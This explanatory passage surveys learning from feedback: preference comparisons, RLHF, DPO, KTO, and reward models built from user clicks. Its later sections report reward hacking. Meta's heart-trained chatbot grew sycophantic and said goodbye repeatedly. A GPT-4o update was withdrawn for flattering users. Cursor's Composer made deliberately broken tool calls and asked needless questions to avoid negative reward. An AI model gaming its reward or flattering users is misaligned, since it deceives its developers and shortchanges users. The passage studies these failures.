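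No one can list every hypothesis for a realistic task, so the practical version of HELiX uses a language model to propose a few. In the experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed up to three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than having the model reason to a single action, but it used about four times as many tokens. Both methods received the same feedback, so the experiment supports this way of exploring but doesn't test whether learning from words is better than learning from rewards. It also left the model's weights unchanged. The exponential advantage in the table therefore applies to an agent that reasons about what a comment rules out, and a training method that reduces the comment to a score may lose it.

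### When the feedback is wrong or misread

The guarantee depends on the feedback being right on average and on the agent reading it correctly. If a reviewer keeps blaming step 3 when the fault is in step 4, the agent will discard every hypothesis in which step 3 was right, including the true one. HELiX never brings back a discarded hypothesis, so the agent will keep searching among wrong ones. A pass/fail check would have been slower, but it would not have ruled out the true hypothesis.

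Occasional random errors do less harm than systematic ones, because HELiX scores each hypothesis by its average fit and allows some margin for error. Systematic errors do harm on every attempt. Xu and colleagues show that if the agent's reward estimates are off by up to $\delta$, the bound on regret grows by $2\delta$ per attempt. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.05, the agent could lose an extra 0.1 each time, and more practice would not reduce that loss. A verifier that wrongly assesses the feedback causes a similar loss.

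To check the assumption that feedback is unbiased, Xu and colleagues reviewed ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals at about 96% of the steps. This suggests that the model interprets feedback well, but Battleship always reports hits and misses accurately, whereas human reviewers and LLM judges can make mistakes.

### Few bits about the right thing

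Reinforcement learning works surprisingly well on language models, given how little information a pass/fail reward carries. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made a large gain on AIME from about 5.3 million rollouts. At one bit each, that is about two-thirds of a megabyte of feedback.

A plausible explanation is that the reward provides few bits, but nearly all of them concern the goal. Predicting a text token by token provides far more bits, but most concern word choice, sentence order or layout, which have little to do with whether the solution is right. For someone who only wants correct answers, much of the training goes into learning irrelevant details.

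The best evidence for this comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 76% before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues argue that when a model makes many attempts, whatever leads to success keeps turning up in the rewarded ones, while irrelevant differences cancel out. A worked example doesn't show which details matter, so supervised fine-tuning has to treat every token as equally important.

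The comparison has two weaknesses. The model did not write the worked solutions, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning may behave differently when it does. The model also comes from the Qwen family, which may have been pre-trained on similar problems. If so, the 13 numbers may have brought out a skill the model already had. For this reason, Thinking Machines used a Llama model in their main tests.

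The objection is right that counting bits doesn't measure their value. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best of several trained models. Picking one of eight conveys at most three bits, but even one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. The number of bits still limits what a model can learn, though. A few useful bits are enough when the model is already close to the goal and sometimes succeeds, but they could not teach it a language from scratch, and they don't help on problems it always fails.

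The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on but brings fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pre-training. The article presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it.

### More than one bit without words

The limit of one bit per rollout applies when the only reward is a single pass/fail at the end, not to reinforcement learning in general. If something marks each of $T$ steps right or wrong, the learner can receive up to $T$ bits, which can be more than it would learn from a vague comment. With five separate marks on each database repair, the agent could test options for all five steps at once and would need at most 10 attempts, compared with 46 when it learns only the position of the first error.

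A single number can carry more than one bit. A score for how many of the five steps were right would carry about 1.3 bits on the first random attempt. The Oxford Martin article notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but suggests that a model could extract at most a few useful ones. GRPO would apply the same advantage to all five steps, right or wrong, so much of the extra information would be hard to use.

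Separate marks avoid this problem because each step can have its own advantage. But they are hard to get, because someone has to judge every step, and in most real tasks a step is not simply right or wrong. A reviewer may find it easier to write that the backup dates from after the fault, which also gives a reason that the marks leave out.

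## Preference comparisons

No program can verify that a summary is good or a reply is tactful, so for such tasks developers ask people, or models used in their place, which of two outputs is better. Each answer is a *preference comparison*. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually means fitting a reward model to many comparisons, then training the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

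### Why comparisons and not scores

People use rating scales differently. Two reviewers who agree about a draft may give it 7 and 5 out of 10, and a reviewer who has just read three terrible drafts may mark the fourth generously. Asking reviewers to choose the better of two drafts avoids this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgements to train agents to control simulated robots and play video games, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

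Part of the advantage of comparisons over scores remains even when the feedback doesn't come from people. Christiano and colleagues also fitted reward models to error-free scores and error-free comparisons, both computed from the task's true reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons still worked much better, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the video games, neither was consistently better.

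Comparisons are still noisy. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the researchers hired and closely coached people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. These labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, while chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), people agreed with each other on 65% of pairs when both summaries came from good models, and on 87% when one model was much worse.

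### From pairs to a reward model

To turn comparisons into a reward, researchers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

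For a language model, the reward model is typically a copy of the model with an added layer that outputs one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over the collected pairs. This pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, even when the winner already scores higher. The push is 2.7 times as strong when the winner scores 1 point lower than the loser as when it scores 1 point higher.

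Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged 0.

The policy then trains to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_\pi(y), \qquad \rho_\pi(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

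Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\rho_\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability under the policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which averages out to $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

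### Three experiments, 2017 to 2022

In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model scored each step, and these scores were added up to give the clip's score, so a judgement about a whole clip could train a reward for each action. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the formula would otherwise give a mistaken choice almost zero probability when one clip scored much higher than the other.

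With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in most of the simulated robot tasks. They did less well on the Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

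When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on forever. Collecting new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour during training prevented this.

The 2020 work applied the method to language models, using 64,832 comparisons of summaries of posts, or at most 8 kilobytes of feedback at one bit each. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for their summaries over the posters'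 by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the best model.

OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and ranked several outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. The researchers then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts.

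The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Scores on some public benchmarks fell, but mixing in some of the original pre-training recovered most of the loss. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

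### Direct preference optimisation

This pipeline needs a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop that keeps generating text. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal with one supervised training step on the pairs. It starts from the penalised reward above. Define a new policy that multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

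$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the penalised reward and averaging over the policy's answers gives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \rho_\pi(y)\big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

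The policy cannot change $Z(x)$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this reward. It is no use directly, because nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible text. But the definition also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss for the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, is then:

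$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)$$

The policy replaces the reward model. Its implied score for an answer is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training started. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one when the ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of about 22,000. For a 200-token answer, this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each token, if the rejected answer's probability doesn't change.

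Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implied scores rank the pair wrongly, and without this weighting the model's text can degenerate. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. The largest model in these tests had 6 billion parameters, but developers have since used DPO on much larger ones, such as Llama 3.

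DPO removes the reward model but keeps its assumptions. Basic DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it lacks the fresh comparisons that corrected the Pong player. Rafailov and colleagues left open how far a policy trained this way would exploit errors in its implied reward. When one answer always wins, Bradley–Terry implies an infinite reward gap, so DPO keeps pushing the loser's probability towards zero, however strong the penalty is set. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) avoids this by maximising a quantity that can't exceed 1, the probability of beating the reference model's answers.

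### What one label leaves out

Suppose a reviewer compares two database repairs. One is quick but skips saving the current files, and the other is slow and saves them. The reviewer picks the slow one, but the label does not record why. The reviewer may have been judging the saved files, a clearer log, or an incidental difference in layout.

The reward model has to infer why some outputs are preferred from what the winners in many pairs have in common, and it can infer wrongly. If longer summaries tend to win because they cover more, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Comparisons can also train an agent to flatter its judges if flattering answers tend to win.

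The label also omits the strength of the preference, so a narrow win and a large one look the same. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from how consistently judges choose the same output. Under the model, they pick the better output 73% of the time when the gap between the two scores is 1 and 88% when it is 2. With ten repeats of the same pair, those rates give about seven wins and about nine, a difference that chance could easily hide. Most pairs get only one or two labels, so the reward model estimates strength by pooling pairs it treats as similar.

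### When judges disagree

Inferring a small reward gap from inconsistent choices makes sense for one hesitant judge, but less sense for a crowd. Suppose six users in ten slightly prefer answer A to answer B, while A seriously harms the other four. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the six and 10 points less to each of the four, B is better by 34 points in total. But A wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B. Ten users who barely cared and each chose A 60% of the time would produce the same data.

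Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that fitting one reward to comparisons from people with different, unobserved aims ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the alternatives. Adding or removing a weak alternative can therefore change which of two other answers gets the higher reward.

Comparisons can also run in a circle, even if every judge is consistent. Here are ten judges ranking three answers:

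| Judges | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Suppose ten judges compare three outputs in pairs. A beats B by eight votes to two, B beats C by six to four, and C beats A by six to four. A reward model that gives the three pairs equal weight ranks A first because A has the highest average win rate, even though most judges prefer C to A.

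*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a model to predict which of two given answers people would prefer, instead of assuming that each answer has a score. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues mention the same idea from earlier theory, where it is called a *von Neumann winner*. In the example, this policy answers C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. A rival that always gives the same answer, whether A, B or C, wins exactly half its comparisons against it.

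Nash learning handles circular preferences well, but it doesn't help the four users whom answer A harms. When A and B are the only options, the policy that no other policy beats always answers A, because the method still counts every vote equally. Nash learning changes how training uses comparisons, but the comparisons don't record how strongly each user prefers an answer.

### Getting more from each judgement

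One remedy is to show more answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues already did this, but broke each ranking into pairs before training. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, train on the choice itself. If a judge picks the best answer from a set $S$, the natural extension of Bradley–Terry is:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}$$

With two answers, this reduces to the original formula. Naming the best two of five answers in order has 20 possible outcomes, so it can give up to 4.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two answers. Tang and Feng also tried a formula, Mallows-RMJ, that uses only the order of the answers. For example, if the chance of picking an answer halves with each place down the ranking, the best of three answers wins 57% of the time, no matter how much better it is than the other two.

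After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained, another model compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 questions. The columns show how often the trained model won, before and after adjusting for answer length.

| Training method | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| DPO on all pairs from the top-two rankings | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Mallows-RMJ on pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% |
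| Mallows-RMJ on the top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% |

About two-thirds of the 12.8-point gain over DPO came from changing the formula and the rest from the richer choice. Adjusting for answer length removes nearly all of the gain, so much of it may come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the gain was 4.6 points without a length adjustment. Asking for a top three or top four instead gave mixed results. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to rank and so add noise, but their rankings came from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would rank the answers.

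Another remedy is to use cheap labels from an LLM judge and correct its biases. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, the answer they see first, and text like their own. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects the DPO loss $L$ with a small set of pairs that have labels from both sources:

$$L = L_{\text{AI label}}^{\text{large set}} - \left(L_{\text{AI label}}^{\text{small set}} - L_{\text{human label}}^{\text{small set}}\right)$$

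The bracket estimates how far the judge's errors distort the loss. If the judge agrees with people on every pair in the small set, the bracket is zero. The method also reweights the small set so that its answers resemble those in the large set.

In the tests, Xia and colleagues deliberately biased the judge, so it agreed with the reliable labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. One pair in five had a reliable label.

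| Task | DPO on mixed labels | With correction | DPO on reliable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The figures are win rates, against the untrained model's text for the reviews and against answers in the dataset for the other tasks. The correction closes between a quarter and a little over half of the gap. However, the "human" labels came from a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, rather than from people. Haiku also judged the final summaries and dialogue, and the gains were smaller when a separate GPT model was the judge. At best, the method recovers the comparisons that people would have made, so it still lacks the information that comparisons leave out.

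The most direct way to recover the missing aspect is to ask annotators for it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed annotators two videos of a robot at work and let them name the aspects worth comparing, such as speed, care or hygiene, then pick a winner on each. For example, a robot serving toast may use its fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. People struggle to say which attempt is better overall, but they can easily say which is more hygienic and which avoids dropping the toast.

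For the toast task, 295 pairs of videos gave 1,477 labels on 41 aspects. Each label took about half as long to collect as an overall preference, because one viewing served several labels. The reward model takes the aspect's name, $l$, as an input and applies Bradley–Terry to one aspect at a time:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \text{ on } l) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid l) - r(B \mid l)\big)$$

Torne and colleagues train the policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad. They give it each attempt's scores as separate extra inputs instead of adding them together. When the policy is in use, an operator asks for high scores on the aspects that matter, and can change the request without retraining.

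Across four tasks with real robots, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 attempts per method on each task. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the recorded attempts were fast only on the left. With separate scores, the policy combined "right peg" with "fast" and placed nuts on that peg faster than any attempt in its data. Training on overall preferences with the same number of labels didn't achieve this. On another simulated task, rearranging objects, the two methods had similar success rates, 84% and 79%, with a wide margin of error.

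This approach records more of the annotator's judgement than an ordinary comparison does, though still not the reason behind it. The operator, rather than the annotator, now has to weigh the aspects against each other by choosing the target scores. Torne and colleagues note that this choice is not yet automatic, and that each trained policy accepts only a fixed list of aspects.

### Comparisons beside other feedback

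Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice, which treats human feedback as evidence about a hidden reward, puts comparisons on the same footing as other channels. The learner needs to know the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person chose from, and a *grounding* $\psi$, which turns each option into something the agent could do. The chance of choosing option $c$ is then:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

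In this formula, $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two rollouts to choose from and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In the database repair example, the person chooses from two options when comparing, ten when correcting step 3, and 100,000 when demonstrating the full solution.

A larger set of options usually makes the choice more informative. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If both paths in a comparison reach the goal, the answer can reveal that the person dislikes paths over the rug, but not that they want the robot to reach the goal. A demonstration reveals both, because the person could have shown a path that stopped short. In their experiments, the robot learned most from demonstrations when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.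 But nobody observes these larger sets, so the learner may assume the wrong one. If an engineer considered only three possible repairs, a learner that assumes 100,000 will infer far too much from the choice.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested whether the dominance of comparisons is justified. They trained separate reward models on six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between such groups. They then used each reward model to train agents in ten simulated environments, including robot walking and motorway driving.

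Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions lost less accuracy than those trained on ratings and comparisons. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single one for one running robot but helped little for a walking one. A reward model's accuracy also predicted its usefulness poorly. The model trained on demonstrations gave scores that correlated weakly with the true reward, yet it trained a simulated humanoid almost to expert level.

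A program generated all this feedback from the true reward. It could rate 10,000 clips on a consistent scale and calculate the average reward of a group of situations, which no person could do reliably. Metz and colleagues therefore show that comparisons have no general advantage as data. They could not test whether people find comparisons easier to get right, which was Christiano and colleagues' reason for using them.

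## Thumbs up, thumbs down and signals from ordinary use

A reviewer has to see two database repairs to compare them, but most users of an AI system see only one answer. A thumbs up or thumbs down on that answer is *binary feedback*. It costs the developer very little because users give it as they work, and it comes from actual users instead of hired labellers.

### Few clicks and a lot of silence

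Most users never give thumbs feedback; Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, put the share who do at 1–3%. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of the model's messages get a "Love reaction" (a heart), as Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). A label that rare carries about 0.011 bits per message on average, so it takes nearly six million messages to match the information in the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used. The operator of a popular chatbot can collect that many without paying labelers.

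The clicks are also a skewed sample. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often send one to end a conversation warmly. Someone who pastes a working command into a terminal has less reason to send one.

A user who gives no feedback may have liked the answer or disliked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a user can be happy with an answer and not copy it. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy small talk, even when they like it.

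Even a clear thumbs down on a repair doesn't show which other repair would have been better, so it doesn't provide the pair of repairs that the Bradley–Terry model requires.

### KTO: comparing an answer with the policy's own drift

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing second answer with a reference point. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their *prospect theory* holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and feel each further gain or loss less than the one before.

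Like DPO, KTO takes an answer's score from the change in its probability, $\log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y)$. The loss for one labelled answer is:

$$L(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log \rho_{\pi_\theta}(y))\big)\big] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

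The reference point, $z_0$, is the policy's overall drift from the reference model, measured as a KL divergence. A good answer lowers the loss only to the extent that its probability has risen by more than $z_0$. DPO uses the rejected answer as the reference point instead.

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would mean generating new text at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average $\log \rho$ over these mismatched pairs, and use 0 if the average is negative. If the policy becomes more likely to write cheerful text whatever the question, cheerful answers also become more probable after mismatched prompts, so $z_0$ rises and the loss on good answers hardly falls. To lower that loss, the policy has to raise the probability of a good answer more after its own prompt than after other prompts.

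KTO learns most from answers whose score is near $z_0$ and almost nothing from answers far above or below it. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer labelled good that scores 50 below $z_0$ has about 1/38 of the effect of one that scores exactly $z_0$. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's weighting helps if the label on a badly scored answer was a mis-click, but not if the answer was a hard example that the policy needed to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason.

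The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. If avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing excellent ones, as in preventing toxic text, the bad examples can have the larger total weight.

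### How KTO compares with DPO

For most of their tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs, labelling each winner good and each loser bad. They call this assumption naive because the winner of a pair can still be a poor answer. Still, KTO did about as well as DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when both followed supervised fine-tuning. On the GSM8K word problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO.

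KTO might have benefited from pairs of answers to the same prompt in its data, so Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the good examples when training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. KTO still beat DPO. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs, though each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

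Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code and data, changing only the method. On GSM8K, KTO and DPO were level at 0.5 billion parameters. KTO led by 2 points at 1.5 billion and 1 point at 3 billion, but trailed by almost 4 points at 7 billion. Li also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 versions of DPO, including KTO. None was significantly better than the original DPO. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. The ranking of KTO, DPO and other methods changed from task to task, and the choice of training data often mattered more than the method.

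None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users of a real product, so they provide little evidence about the case KTO suits best. KTO's main advantage is that it can learn from labels that DPO can't use. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary or very noisy feedback and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs.

The two methods also treat disagreement differently. Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the best policy under KTO's default weights always answers A. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy can still favour B if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B as A. Following the majority is sensible if the minority labels are mistakes, but not if answer A harms the people who prefer B.

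### A classifier that predicts hearts

Binary labels can also train a reward model. Han and colleagues at Meta took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and replaced its output layer with one that estimates the probability of a heart. Each of their million training examples contained a prompt, the model's answer, up to ten earlier turns of conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

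A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues *upsampled* them to 10% of the training data. This inflates the classifier's estimates, so an estimate of 10% corresponds to a real chance of roughly 0.1%. But upsampling shouldn't change which of two answers scores higher, and training depends on that ranking.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down, 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot probably click more and return more often.

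The classifier predicted users' clicks well. Han and colleagues compared its average score for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the change in hearts when each version went live, and found a correlation of 0.95.

They then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters using three reward models: one for helpfulness, one for safety and the heart classifier. Each scored answers to its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts varied. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

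| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains of 9.7% and 28% were statistically significant but amount to about 100 and 280 extra hearts per million messages. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores also fell in both versions. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

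Replies became more cheerful, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn.

The classifier had learned when people click as well as what they like. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset the low scores. The live test shows that the policy got better at earning hearts, but it doesn't show that the policy served people better. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 and withdrew a GPT-4o update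 that flattered users.

### Separating dislike from silence

Meta's classifier treats every message without a heart as a negative example. Wang and colleagues try to correct this by splitting the chance of a click into two parts:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user liked the answer}) \times P(\text{user was inclined to act})$$

ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate the chance that a user liked an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user was inclined to copy it. Suppose these estimates are 60% and 50%. Three groups of users wouldn't copy the answer: those who liked it but weren't inclined to copy it (30% of all users), those who disliked it but would have copied a good one (20%), and those who neither liked it nor were inclined to copy (20%). Together they make up 70% of users, so the chance that a user who didn't copy the answer liked it is 30/70, or 43%. Training counts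 the answer as 43% good and 57% bad. In casual chat, where only 5% of users might be inclined to copy anything, not copying would barely change the estimate, from 60% to 59%.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets with known labels, hiding most of the labels to simulate users who rarely click. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers, a model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, while ImplicitRM explained 52%. On a safety dataset, the figures were 55% and 79%. A policy trained with the corrected reward model was also safer, scoring 0.93 on the HarmBench safety test instead of 0.84.

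Real clicks will be harder to interpret. A 30% copy rate could mean that users like 60% of responses and copy half of the ones they like, or that they like 30% and copy all of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated shares of each group are right, but clicks alone can't confirm those estimates. The method also assumes that every click means approval.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

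Programmers give feedback on a suggested edit by keeping it, deleting it or complaining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on this feedback. The editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor turns the responses into rewards. The post doesn't give the formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.

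Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current model. Cursor computes the rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version, then releases it to users if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle takes only about five hours, the training data stays close to on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model being trained. This reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues note that the signal is still noisy and needs large batches.

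In live tests with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no margins of error.

The model also found two ways to game the reward:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so such an attempt could never receive a negative reward. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
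- **Unnecessary questions.** The model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

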